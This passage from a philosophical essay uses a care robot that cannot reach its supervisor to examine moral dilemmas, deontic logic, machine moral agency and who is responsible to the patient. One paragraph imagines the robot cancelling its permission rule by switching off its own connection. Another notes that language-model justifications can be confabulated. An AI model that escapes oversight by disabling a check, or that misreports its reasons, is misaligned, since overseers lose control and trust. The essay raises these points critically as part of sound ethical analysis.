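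This move draws on a comparison between moral conflicts and conflicts of belief and desire. If two beliefs conflict, at least one is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* reports Williams's view that rationality therefore requires people to regard conflicts of belief, but not ethical conflicts, as ultimately eliminable. Someone with incompatible desires has not made a mistake that further inquiry could correct. Williams returned to agglomeration twenty years later when he discussed Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail for Troy. Fives (2024) explains that moral philosophers cannot dismiss Agamemnon's conflict using "ought implies can" alone, because he can kill his daughter and he can refrain. They also need agglomeration to combine his two obligations into a single impossible one.

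Giving up agglomeration altogether costs too much, according to Beirlaen. Mary has promised to meet one friend at the gym at seven and another at the airport at ten. If she can do both, she surely ought to do both. Beirlaen's stronger example, which he takes from the philosopher John Horty, concerns a man named Smith. By law, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service. As a pacifist, he ought not to fight. He should therefore perform alternative service, but standard deontic logic reaches that conclusion only by first combining the two obligations. Beirlaen proposes that we combine obligations only when the agent can satisfy them together:

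(O(A) ∧ O(B) ∧ ◊(A ∧ B)) → O(A ∧ B)

This rule gives the right answer for Mary and Smith, and it doesn't oblige the nurse to be in two rooms at once. However, changing agglomeration doesn't answer the argument from deontic consistency, because that argument doesn't use agglomeration. Defenders of dilemmas who follow Williams must also reject inheritance or deontic consistency.

### Rob's case in deontic logic

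Scheutz and Malle derive O(¬give) from the ban and the lack of permission, and O(give) from the duty to relieve pain. They agree that these two obligations do not contradict each other on their own. To reach a contradiction, they combine Rob's obligations into O(give ∧ ¬give) and add the principle ¬O⊥, that nothing logically impossible is obligatory (⊥ stands for any contradiction). Williams would reject the combination because it relies on agglomeration.

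Rejecting agglomeration is not enough to allow a genuine dilemma in Rob's case. His obligations concern the same act, so deontic consistency rules out his having both, even without inheritance or "ought implies can". Someone who thinks Rob is in a genuine dilemma has to reject deontic consistency or describe the case differently.

Williams offers a way to do the latter. It seems that Agamemnon both ought and ought not to kill his daughter, but Williams traces the conflict to two separate obligations, to further the expedition and to refrain from the killing. Agamemnon could satisfy both if no goddess were delaying the fleet. Rob's obligations could likewise be to relieve the patient's pain and to leave decisions about drugs to the supervisor. A working connection might let Rob satisfy both. This describes the case better because it shows what each obligation is for and which change would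 remove the conflict. It also means the argument from deontic consistency again needs inheritance, to get from an obligation to relieve the pain to an obligation to give the drug.

"Ought implies can" may cancel Rob's duty to obtain permission, but not the ban, which Rob can obey by refraining. For the escape that Scheutz and Malle suggest, Rob would need another premise:

¬◊(obtain permission) → ¬O(¬give)

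The claim that the ban lapses whenever Rob cannot obtain permission does not follow from "ought implies can" or any other principle in the two proofs. Whether it is true depends on what the rule is for.

The premise has some appeal when Rob knows that the drug is safe and the supervisor would only have confirmed it, but it is alarming as a general policy because the ban would lapse whenever no human was available to check the robot. A patient who wanted more of a drug could get it by unplugging the router. Rob could free itself from the ban by switching off its wireless connection, as Adams frees himself from his promise by going to the cinema. Scheutz and Malle would have Rob record its reasoning and use it to justify the decision to the supervisor afterwards. The supervisor could reasonably accept that Rob was unable to ask and still object that it should have waited.

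Van Fraassen's 1972 system suggests a better reason to doubt that both of Rob's obligations hold. He writes O(A/B) for "given B, A ought to be the case", so Rob's rules become O(¬give/no permission) and O(give/pain). An obligation that holds under one condition may not hold when a further condition is added. One ought to answer questions truthfully, for example, but not if a truthful answer would help a crime succeed. So neither rule settles what Rob ought to do when the patient is in pain and Rob has no permission. Van Fraassen holds that a decision should rest on what is obligatory given everything the agent knows. In his system, an action and its opposite cannot both be obligatory under the same conditions.

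On this account, Rob has at most one obligation concerning the drug that morning, and which one depends on the value of the possible outcomes. This is close to Ross's view of prima facie duties. One of the system's axioms excludes genuine dilemmas, so the account does not prove that they are impossible. Van Fraassen himself argued against that assumption a year later, in *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973).

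### Why a conflict can make everything obligatory

A conflict between rules is a practical problem for a machine that reasons in standard deontic logic. Suppose its rules yield both of Rob's obligations. It can then prove that turning off the heating is obligatory:

1. O(give)
2. O(¬give)
3. O(give ∧ ¬give), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration
4. Give ∧ ¬give logically implies "turn off the heating", because a contradiction implies everything
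5. O(turn off the heating), from 3 and 4 by inheritance

Logicians call this deontic explosion. The same steps would prove that Rob ought to leave the heating on, or do anything else. A program that used this logic to check whether an action was obligatory could find that every action was. A person would ignore the absurd conclusions, but a robot would do so only if somebody designed it to. Goble (2009), in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, examines alternatives to the standard logic because normative conflicts seem commonplace and the standard logic treats them as impossible.

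Beirlaen's restricted rule blocks line 3, because Rob cannot both give the drug and withhold it, but a longer derivation can reach the same result. If Rob ought to give the drug, then by inheritance it ought to give the drug or turn off the heating. It also ought not to give the drug. Rob can satisfy these last two obligations together by withholding the drug and turning off the heating, so the restricted rule allows it to combine them. The combined obligation implies that Rob ought to turn off the heating. Van der Torre and Tan discuss a version of this problem under the name "van Fraassen's paradox".

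Williams's way of describing conflicts also helps here. If Rob's obligations are to relieve pain and to leave drug decisions to the supervisor, they are only physically incompatible, so no contradiction follows from them by logic alone. The derivation about the heating then fails, as long as inheritance covers only what an action logically implies and not everything it physically necessitates. Beirlaen thinks logics built this way may avoid the known difficulties of restricting agglomeration, but he leaves the detailed axioms for later work.

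In 1973, van Fraassen's solution was to go back to the commands that create the obligations. In his logic, an action is in effect obligatory if some set of commands that the agent could obey together guarantees it. The commands to give the drug and to withhold it each create an obligation, but no set that Rob could obey contains both, so O(give ∧ ¬give) does not follow. An obligation to turn off the heating does not follow either. The obligation to "give the drug or turn off the heating" came entirely from the command to give the drug, which Rob cannot combine with the command to withhold it. Smith, by contrast, can satisfy both of his requirements, and together they guarantee that he performs alternative service.

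Horty showed that van Fraassen's idea fits naturally into default logic, a logic of rules that normally apply but can give way to others. When defaults conflict, the logic produces several "extensions", each a coherent set of conclusions that accepts as many defaults as possible. In Rob's case, one extension contains giving the drug and another contains withholding it. Horty derives obligations from extensions in two ways, according to *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If support from a single extension is enough, Rob ought to give the drug and ought to withhold it, but explosion does not follow because no extension contains both. If an obligation needs support from every extension, Rob has no obligation either way about the drug, though it may still have others, such as continuing to call the supervisor. In *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually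 Restricting Aggregation*, Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte instead apply agglomeration "as much as possible". Their logic gives the same results as standard deontic logic when the obligations are consistent.

These logics stop a robot from drawing absurd conclusions, but they do not determine what it should do about the drug. The designer has to add priorities or some other method of choice. It is usually better for the robot to keep both rules than to delete one. Sven Ove Hansson, in a chapter of the *Handbook*, notes that legal codes often contain conflicting norms. A country may allow employers to hire and fire as they please and later pass a law against discrimination. Courts can settle the conflict case by case without removing either norm. Similarly, Rob's failure to reach the supervisor one morning is no reason to delete the permission rule, which will still matter the next time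 the patient asks for a drug that might be dangerous.

### The argument from moral residue

Logic can show what a belief in dilemmas commits someone to, but not whether there are any. The best-known positive argument appeals to moral residue, the guilt, apology or repair that seems called for after one of the obligations has gone unmet. Williams and Marcus gave its classic versions, and Lisa Tessman has defended it more recently in *Moral Failure* (2015). Applied to Sartre's student, it runs as follows:

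1. If he joins the Free French, he will feel remorse or guilt about leaving his mother.
2. That feeling will be appropriate.
3. If he stays, he will feel remorse or guilt about not fighting.
4. That feeling will be equally appropriate.
5. Remorse and guilt are appropriate only if a person has done something wrong.
6. So he will do something wrong whichever he chooses.

The argument is most persuasive in Sophie's case. She will feel terrible guilt whichever child she saves, and we would think something was morally wrong with her if she did not. Marcus concludes that guilt remains appropriate, according to an abstract of her paper on PhilArchive.

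McConnell objects that the emotion may be regret. Remorse includes the belief that one has acted wrongly, but regret requires only that something good was lost or something bad happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain but can rightly believe that she did nothing wrong. Since regret can be as painful as remorse, we cannot tell from the strength of the emotion which of the two Sophie ought to feel. Insisting that she ought to feel remorse assumes that she has done wrong, which the argument was supposed to prove. The objection shows that premises 2 and 4 need independent support, but it does not show that they are false. A defender of dilemmas can reply that a mother who has given up her child owes that child more than regret.

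Opponents can also deny premise 5, or the similar claim that only a wrongdoer owes an apology. Ross's promise-breaker owes something to the friend left waiting, even though stopping to help the accident victims was right. Sayre-McCord agrees that someone may owe an apology after doing the right thing. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn gives a case without a conflict of obligations. A coach rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda, then encourages Belinda and gives her some tips. This is ordinary decency, and nobody would infer from it that Belinda should have been on the team.

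Guilt is harder to separate from wrongdoing. McConnell describes Bill, who is driving carefully on a snowy day when a seven-year-old boy on a sledge slides under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen the boy and is not at fault, but he feels something very like guilt. Most people understand this, and would be disturbed if he calmly announced that he owed the parents nothing. His guilt may be a natural and even admirable response, even if it involves a mistaken judgement that he did wrong. If so, expecting Sophie to feel guilty does not establish that she did wrong. Some moral psychologists explain such guilt as an automatic response to breaking what is normally a moral rule, whether or not the person was justified.

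Tessman has a further argument that does not depend only on feelings. She distinguishes negotiable requirements, whose violation some other good can make up for, from non-negotiable ones, whose violation causes a harm that nobody should have to bear. If two non-negotiable requirements conflict, the agent cannot avoid failing morally. Alan Donagan argued that even absolute moral rules need not conflict, because each has unstated conditions that explain its apparent exceptions. Tessman's distinction counts against treating Rob's original case as a genuine dilemma. Hours of agony may be a harm that nobody should have to bear, but a prompt report to the supervisor could largely make up for breaking the permission rule, at least when the drug is harmless.

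### One or the other

Those who deny that genuine dilemmas are possible still have to explain symmetrical cases, in which neither obligation overrides the other. Zimmerman and others reply that the agent has a single obligation to do A or B, written O(A ∨ B). Brink likewise holds that Sophie ought to save one child or the other. In standard deontic logic, O(A ∨ B) does not imply O(A) or O(B), just as a duty to post a letter today does not imply a duty to post it in the morning.

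The disjunctive reply is natural in many cases. If someone can afford a worthwhile donation to only one of several deserving charities, hardly anyone thinks that person must do wrong. But nobody in need has a particular claim on the donor, whereas both children have a claim on Sophie, and both spouses have one on Rob when only one dose is left. Opponents can say that each patient has a claim to fair treatment but not to the dose itself. Rob could then draw lots, give the drug to the winner and do whatever else it can for the other. This account is convincing for the couple but less so for Sophie, because choosing either child means taking part in the other's murder, and some philosophers accept the disjunctive reply for conflicting obligations but not for conflicting prohibitions.

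In Rob's original case, the reply would give Rob a peculiar disjunctive obligation, to give the drug or not give it, which Rob will satisfy whatever it does. If neither of the original obligations overrides the other, opponents of dilemmas should say that Rob may do either.

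## What it means to say that a robot has an obligation

The dispute over whether Rob is in a genuine dilemma assumes that Rob can have obligations, which many philosophers deny. They can still understand "Rob ought to relieve the pain", just as anyone can understand "the alarm ought to ring at seven". But "ought" can mean several things when the subject is a machine, and what counts as a dilemma depends on the meaning.

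### Three readings of "the robot ought to"

- On the literal reading, the robot itself has a moral obligation, as a human carer would. If it fails to meet the obligation and has no excuse, it has done wrong.
- On the encoded reading, the robot carries a requirement that its makers built into it. If it fails to meet the requirement, it has malfunctioned or its requirements conflict.
- On the proxy reading, the people who build, own or deploy the robot have the obligation, and the robot acts for them.

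If Rob literally has obligations, it is in the same position as a nurse who cannot reach a doctor. If neither obligation overrides the other, Rob does wrong whether or not it gives the drug, and any guilt or apology called for afterwards must be Rob's.

On the encoded reading, the dilemma lies in Rob's program, which contains two requirements that Rob cannot both satisfy while the line is down. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) works with obligations of roughly this kind. It builds moral considerations into the loop in which an artificial agent plans and acts, and notes that such agents often have explicit commitments from users' assignments, teamwork or obligations they adopted earlier. An engineer can check whether such commitments conflict without asking whether machines have free will. But an encoded requirement need not be moral. A thief could program a robot to empty medicine cupboards, and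 a chess program that makes an illegal move has malfunctioned rather than cheated. The encoded reading can also miss a real moral problem. If the designers delete the rule about pain, Rob's program no longer contains a conflict, but the patient suffers just as much.

On the proxy reading, the care provider ought to relieve the patient's pain and ought to have a qualified person approve each dose. Whether it faces a dilemma depends on what it can do, which is usually more than Rob can. If a nurse nearby can come and approve the drug, the provider can meet both obligations even though Rob cannot. If nobody there knows that the line is dead, nobody is making a choice that morning, because the people responsible decided months earlier what the robot should do if a call failed. The two obligations may also belong to different people. If the supervisor is responsible for approvals and a nursing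 manager for the patient's comfort, the case is more like that of Sally and Frank, the parents who each needed the last doll in the shop, than that of one person with two promises.

The term "artificial moral agent" hides these differences. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a demanding sense, in which such an agent has rights and responsibilities, from an undemanding sense, borrowed from software engineering, in which questions of responsibility do not arise.

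### Moor's scale of ethical agents

Moor, who supplied the term "implicit ethical agent", placed it on a scale of four kinds of agent. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* defines an ethical impact agent as one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethics built into their design. An example is a cash machine, which must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can also make ethical judgements, but it has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something) as well. Normal adult humans are the main example.

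Moor says that explicit ethical agents act from ethics, not merely in accordance with it. A cash machine acts in accordance with honesty, but its program contains no representation of honesty. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) accepts that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan also divide explicit agents by scope. A system that applies the rules of war may be useless to a doctor with a question about confidentiality, whereas a general-purpose agent could handle almost any kind of moral problem.

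The medicine dispensers in Finnish homes, with their locks and alarms, are implicit ethical agents. So is a robot that follows a fixed protocol for reminding someone to drink or wash. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the philosopher Alejandro Rosas described the healthcare robots of the time in the same way. Their rules have the form "if the facts are p, do x" and follow from ethical principles, but only the programmers use those principles. In the same paper, the roboticist Alan Winfield reported that the only explicit ethical agents in existence were a handful of laboratory prototypes.

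Robots controlled by language models are harder to classify. Brophy's *Black Box Deployed* (2025) describes two systems, ELLMER and Google's Gemini Robotics, in which a language model coordinates a robot's perception, planning and movement. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), the best current AI systems can reflect capably on moral questions, so a robot built on one could presumably discuss the conflict between pain relief and permission at length. Formosa and Ryan hold that a neural network trained on ethical data could count as an explicit ethical agent. But a robot acts from ethics only if its ethical reasoning guides what it does, and the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its answer.

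Rob's place on the scale depends on how the robot works. If the drug cupboard simply has a lock that opens with the supervisor's code, Rob is an implicit ethical agent. If Rob represents its obligations and reasons about them, as Scheutz and Malle imagine, it is an explicit one. Nothing in the story makes Rob a full ethical agent.

Moor doubts that a robot needs consciousness or free will to act ethically. A chess program has neither, yet it plays well because it receives the right information and processes it properly. The comparison makes it plausible that a robot could choose the right action, but it does not show that the robot would have an obligation to choose it, since a chess program has no obligation to win.

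Others argue that a machine could have free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions. The system must be an agent with goals, have alternative courses of action, and control its actions, in the sense that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. A competent adult signing a contract normally meets these conditions, unlike a sleepwalker. Rob arguably meets them too, if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it wants to reduce pain, believes it lacks permission, and chooses between giving the drug and withholding it. But List says only that people often consider free will a precondition for moral responsibility, so meeting his conditions would not show that Rob is responsible for anything.

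Keshet (*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, 2026) argues that responsibility requires an agent that makes its own commitments, and that language models make none. On this view, their outputs get their meaning from people, and the randomness in how they pick words is not choice. But it is difficult to say what makes a commitment one's own. Gogoshin (*On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, 2023) points out that human values also come at least partly from outside. If getting values from outside were enough to disqualify Rob, it would disqualify the nurse too, so the case against machines has to rest on some other difference.

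### Moral situations and moral roles

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) ask why anyone should build robots that reason morally. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for elderly people is in a morally charged situation, but its trainers only make sure it is safe and reliable, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but a human operator makes the decision. The spread of robots into hospitals therefore does not make moral machines inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that if the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should speak of "safe" robots, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

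As long as the phone works, Rob is like Corti, because Rob reports the pain and the supervisor decides. When the line fails, Rob's program determines what happens to the patient, even if Rob leaves the drug in the cupboard. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, argues more generally that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, fully automating the task gives the machine a moral role. Designers could make the machine freeze whenever a moral question came up, but Fossa notes that it would then no longer function autonomously.

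Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can answer that the designers should not have automated this task. The designers could keep a human carer within reach or not let Rob handle unscheduled drugs, which is how the existing dispensers avoid the problem. This is sensible advice about what to build, but it does not show that a robot with a moral role could have no obligations. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mainly set out to challenge the reasons for building such robots.

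Calling a robot "safe" doesn't cover everything that matters. Fossa imagines a patient whose body is very weak but whose judgement is sound, and who decides to stop eating. A robot keeps feeding her without hurting her physically. The robot is safe, but many people would think that it wrongs her, or that somebody wrongs her by using it.

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who have spent years developing ethical principles for an elder-care robot, agree with the critics about responsibility. In their contribution to the same paper, they say that machines lack the qualities that lead people to hold one another responsible. They welcome this because they want a machine's designers and builders to be blamed for its unethical behaviour. They also describe a dilemma as a conflict between two or more prima facie duties, and their robot has to weigh such duties continually. These positions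 are consistent if the robot's duties are encoded ones. Fossa likewise thinks that van Wynsberghe and Robbins's criticism applies only to people who believe artificial moral agents are essentially the same as human ones.

### Sparrow's argument from remorse

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, attacks the literal reading. Drawing on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, he begins with the case of Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If treatment continues, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well.

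Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments, and Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about his car. Brian and Charles are sensible because anyone competent could solve their problems for them, but Adam is foolish because the decision remains his. If he later thinks it was wrong, he will feel remorse about what he decided, not about the app's deliberations.

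The argument can be broken into these steps:

1. A moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, who remains responsible for the decision no matter who gives advice.
2. A decision belongs to someone in this way only if it makes sense to think of them feeling remorse for it.
3. Remorse makes sense only for a being whose life could be ruined by guilt or changed by forgiveness, and whose face and body let others tell real remorse from pretence.
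4. Machines have no such lives, faces or bodies.
5. So machines do not face moral dilemmas, and their designers or users do.

Gogoshin tests the claim about advice by changing the story. Hal, an AI system, has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide and time is running out, so he asks Hal which decision best fits his values and his father's. Asking Hal seems much less foolish. But Gogoshin agrees that Adam alone is responsible for the outcome, so the example supports taking advice from machines without undermining the first premise.

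Decisions in professional care are often less personal than Adam's, since hospitals write protocols partly so that a patient's treatment will not depend on which nurse is on duty. Sparrow can accept this, because he doesn't think the personal nature of ethics means that two people in the same situation may do different things and be equally right. A nurse who follows a protocol is still responsible for following it.

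The premise about remorse is more doubtful. Gogoshin suggests that a machine might detect what matters morally and be moved by it without being able to feel remorse. The Andersons go further and argue that ethical robots should not have emotions at all, because emotions often lead people to behave badly. In their view, a robot needs only to recognise the feelings of others and respond to them properly. These replies make it plausible that a machine could behave well, but Sparrow already accepts that machines can make better or worse choices and show people more or less respect, while denying that the choices are the machines' own.

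A stronger objection is that obligation does not seem to depend on the capacity for remorse. A man incapable of remorse still ought not to steal from his patients. Sparrow could reply that the premise requires only that remorse would make sense in a human life like this man's. But the argument would then depend on what kind of life a being has, and philosophers who base obligation on reason will not accept that condition. The philosopher Erica Neely, also writing in Poulsen and colleagues' paper, notes that Kant's ethics is meant to apply to all rational beings, whether or not they have feelings. *Artificial Persons* similarly argues that an AI system without sentience could in principle have a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and so count as a person in the political philosopher John Rawls's sense.

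Véliz (2021) defends the opposite view in *Moral zombies*. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. Véliz compares algorithms to zombies and argues that algorithms are not moral agents. The comparison is particularly relevant to Rob, whose main duty concerns pain. Rob can detect a grimace and rank excruciating pain above a slight ache, but if it has never felt anything, it is hard to see how it could understand why the difference matters. A defender of moral machines can reply that acting correctly on the difference is enough, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

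Sparrow's claims about faces and bodies are the weakest part of the argument. He says that no output from a machine could remove the doubt about whether it reflects the machine's inner state, whereas we normally see the emotion in a person's face and have no reason to doubt it. But a completely paralysed person can feel remorse without showing it, so expression can matter only as evidence. The premise that current care robots lack the right kind of life is much more secure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that people's moral decisions affect their own lives in a way that a "moral" language model's would not. Rob does not lose sleep, lose a licence or have to face the patient's daughter after making the wrong choice.

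Brophy avoids this dispute by assuming that language models are not moral agents and asking whether their behaviour reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do. He proposes ten criteria for judging them. Context sensitivity, for instance, would require Rob to treat agony differently from a headache. Metaethical awareness would require it to acknowledge that people reasonably disagree about breaking the permission rule, and corrigibility to accept correction afterwards. Critics may call this "moral fakery", like an actor playing a virtuous person. Brophy accepts the comparison, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to use a robot, but Brophy concedes Sparrow's main point by adopting it, and he expects responsibility to lie collectively with designers, companies or regulators.

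### Who answers to the patient

Suppose Rob withholds the drug and the patient spends four hours in agony. The patient can reasonably expect an explanation, an apology if someone was at fault, and an attempt to put things right. A robot without guilt can provide only some of these.

Rob can contribute most to the explanation. Winfield thinks an elderly person should be able to ask a care robot "why did you just do that?", or what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine, and get a plain answer. If Rob reasons from explicit rules, it can report the rules it applied. A language model may instead produce what Brophy calls a "sound confabulation", a coherent justification that may not reflect how the decision was made. Brophy defends this partly by arguing that people also often make up their reasons afterwards. Such a justification may show that the decision was defensible, but the patient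 also needs somebody to find out what happened, or it may happen again the next night.

An apology expresses regret and accepts responsibility, and Rob can do neither if Sparrow and the Andersons are right. The Andersons also think it wrong to deceive vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them, which counts against programming Rob to sound sorry. Rosas disagrees, because he thinks a care robot may imitate feelings without deceiving anyone as long as it really follows the ethical principles behind them. His argument works better for a kind tone of voice than for an apology, because a patient who hears "I am sorry" may think that someone has accepted responsibility when nobody has. Rob could deliver an apology from the care provider, as long as it made clear whose apology it was.

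Punishing the robot would achieve little. Moor suggests that people could hold a robot causally responsible and then repair or reprogram it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) explains that penalties do not work on machines as they do on people, because designers can give a system an aversion to penalties and just as easily remove it, along with any memory of it. The paper concludes that AI systems must operate within complete networks of human moral agency. Legislators could also make robots legal entities with certain duties, as they have with companies. That might help a patient get compensation, but a person would still have to apologise.

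It is less clear which person should answer. The Andersons name the designers and builders, while Sparrow names the designers, the users or both. In Rob's case, the engineers may have written the permission rule, the provider may have failed to install a second line, and the supervisor may have left the phone in another room. The patient should not have to work out which of them was at fault. The provider put Rob in the home and took on the patient's care, so it should explain what happened, arrange the repair, and then agree with the others on who pays. If the provider cannot say who is responsible, that is a reason not to use the robot. Tigard (2021) observes in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* that people often consider a medical practice permissible only if they can identify who is responsible for it. Sparrow similarly thinks that when the stakes are high enough, designers' and users'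 responsibility may be a strong reason not to use AI.

Sometimes nobody will be at fault. The engineers may have had good reasons for the permission rule, and the line may have failed in a way no one could have foreseen. They would then be in much the same position as Bill, the careful driver who killed a child, and any guilt they felt about the patient's night would not show that they had done wrong.

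In what follows, a robot's obligation is a requirement that its makers or operators have built into it because they are morally obliged to see that it is met. This definition combines the encoded and proxy readings. Rob ought to relieve the patient's pain because the provider is obliged to relieve it and has given Rob the task, whereas a thief's instructions create no obligation for a robot. When two such requirements conflict, the robot selects an action and people are responsible for it. The definition leaves open whether a future machine could have obligations of its own, and how designers, providers and supervisors should share responsibility. Other people may use the word differently, and someone who says that Rob did wrong may well mean it literally.

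## Role-based and intrinsic obligations of a care robot

Most of Rob's obligations are role-based, meaning that it has them because of its position or a task someone has assigned to it. For example, Rob must consult the supervisor before giving medicine. Intrinsic obligations apply to an agent whatever its role. Philosophers usually call these "general obligations" or "natural duties", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the duties not to kill, steal or assault as examples.

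An obligation can be both intrinsic and role-based. A lifeguard must rescue a swimmer in distress, and so, probably, must anyone else who is able to. The lifeguard's job adds to this obligation. Lifeguards have the necessary skills and a contract to use them, so they must go into the water when most people on the beach don't have to. Similarly, anyone who learns something very sensitive about another person should probably keep it secret, but a defence lawyer has a stricter obligation to keep a client's disclosures secret, because lawyers implicitly promise confidentiality and their clients need to be able to trust them.

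Role-based and intrinsic obligations can also conflict. Suppose the client tells the lawyer where a dead body is. The lawyer may have a general obligation to tell the family, but confidentiality forbids it. In the conflict between confidentiality and candour to the court, by contrast, both duties belong to the lawyer's role.

### What the obligations rest on

The Stanford Encyclopedia derives general obligations from agency, so that people have them simply because they are moral agents. Its entry *Special Obligations* instead bases them on the nature of the person to whom they are owed. Suppose a customer in a bar knows that somebody has poisoned the drink of the person in the next seat. The customer must warn that person because he or she is a rational or sentient being. Sitting nearby only makes the warning possible, and anyone else with the same knowledge and opportunity would have the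 same duty. By contrast, a customer who has promised to remind a friend about giving up alcohol for Lent has an obligation that other customers do not share, because it rests on the promise.

If general obligations come from agency alone, a robot that is not a moral agent has none. If they come from the claims of persons, a patient has the same claims whether a nurse or a robot provides the care, and somebody has to make sure that the robot respects them. On the second view, a robot's intrinsic obligations are the requirements that people must build into it whatever its job. For example, a robot lawnmower and a care robot must both avoid injuring people, but only the care robot's role requires it to keep track of a patient's medicine.

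Role-based obligations have more varied grounds, including contracts, promises and the rules of institutions. Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, argues that no single explanation covers them all. Some roles make a vague duty definite, as when everyone ought to help people in need and a tax system sets how much each taxpayer must contribute. Other roles create a new duty by giving one person power over another. A commanding officer knows the details of the mission and her soldiers have to obey her, so she has a special obligation to look after their safety that she cannot delegate. Moreau thinks she has this obligation even if the army's cause is unjust. A largely immobile patient whose medicine is kept by a robot depends similarly on whoever controls the robot, and a provider that creates this dependence owes the patient more than a passer-by does.

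Philosophers also disagree about where a role gets its moral force. Michael Hardimon holds that the force of a role obligation "flows from the role", a definition that Simmons quotes to criticise. Simmons (1996), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, defends a version of the older view that the justification has to come from outside the role, for instance from the agent's agreement to take it on. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, also looks outside the role, deriving police officers' duties partly from the security that policing provides and partly from prior moral principles that limit what officers may do, such as the principle against taking innocent life. Sciaraffa argues that people who identify with a role find meaning and self-determination in carrying out its duties. This may explain why a devoted nurse has reason to follow the ward's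 rules, but it doesn't extend to Rob, who has no wellbeing for the role to contribute to.

Miller goes further and denies that existing robots occupy institutional roles. In his view, a role requires moral judgement and subjection to authority, whereas a robot merely performs tasks under human control. If he is right, the role of carer belongs to the provider and its staff, and Rob performs some of the tasks of that role. Rob's obligations can still be role-based in the sense that people must build them into Rob because they have given it those tasks.

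The word "intrinsic" can be confusing here, because an engineer may use it for anything the designer built into a robot, as opposed to what the robot learns or what a user tells it to do. The rule about the supervisor may be a permanent part of Rob's program, but it is role-based in the moral sense because another provider could reasonably adopt a different rule. An intrinsic obligation may also be missing from the program. For example, nobody may have thought to stop Rob from discussing the patient's incontinence in front of visitors, but the people who deploy Rob still ought to prevent it.

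### Sorting Rob's duties

An example from Moreau helps separate the two kinds. A professor who helps a student escape a library fire would have to help a stranger too. Being the student's teacher is only the occasion for a duty that anyone in the building would have. For each of Rob's duties, we can ask whether a visitor to the patient's room with Rob's knowledge and abilities would also have it.

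| What Rob ought to do | Would a visitor have the same duty? | Kind of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the supervisor before giving medicine | No | Role-based |
| Prepare the patient's meals | Not normally | Role-based |
| Report that the patient's condition is worse | Yes, in an emergency | Both |
| Relieve excruciating pain | Yes, on many views | Both |
| Keep pain as low as possible at all times | No | Role-based |
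| Avoid injuring the patient | Yes | Intrinsic, and part of the job as well |

A visitor has no duty to telephone this supervisor, but does have a duty not to hand out drugs that might be dangerous. The permission rule helps Rob meet that second duty too. But in the original story Rob knows that the drug is harmless, so only the role-based part of the obligation remains.

The obligation to relieve pain is partly intrinsic and partly role-based. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the British philosopher Derek Parfit used the relief of suffering as his example of a reason that applies to everyone who can act on it. A reason is weaker than an obligation, and a visitor does not have to spend the night adjusting the patient's pillows. But if the patient is in agony and the visitor can safely help, it seems wrong for the visitor to do nothing. A visitor who should not give out prescription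 drugs would still have to look for someone who could. The intrinsic obligation therefore requires the visitor to get severe pain relieved, though not necessarily by giving this drug. The instruction to keep pain as low as possible demands more, and only a carer has to follow it.

Consequentialists would distinguish role-based from intrinsic obligations differently. They judge actions solely by how much good they produce, so they recognise only one fundamental duty, to do the most good, and it binds everybody. Giving each patient a particular carer is usually an efficient way of doing good, but the carer's obligations have no weight beyond that. On this view, Rob's obligation to relieve pain is intrinsic, and the permission rule matters only to the extent that following it has good results.

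If pain relief is merely a task, like serving breakfast, then Rob's two obligations both come from the provider, which can rank them or withdraw one. If the provider puts permission first, Rob does its job by waiting, and the patient can complain only about the quality of the service. The conflict is then within a single role, and better instructions would remove it.

If the patient has a claim to relief from anyone who can provide it, the provider's ranking of obligations does not determine which one takes priority. The provider could state in the contract that the robot does not respond to pain, but it would still have to make sure that someone did. The permission rule would then conflict with an obligation that the provider did not create and cannot cancel. A refund would not make up for a night of severe pain, as it might for a late breakfast.

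### When a robot answers to several people

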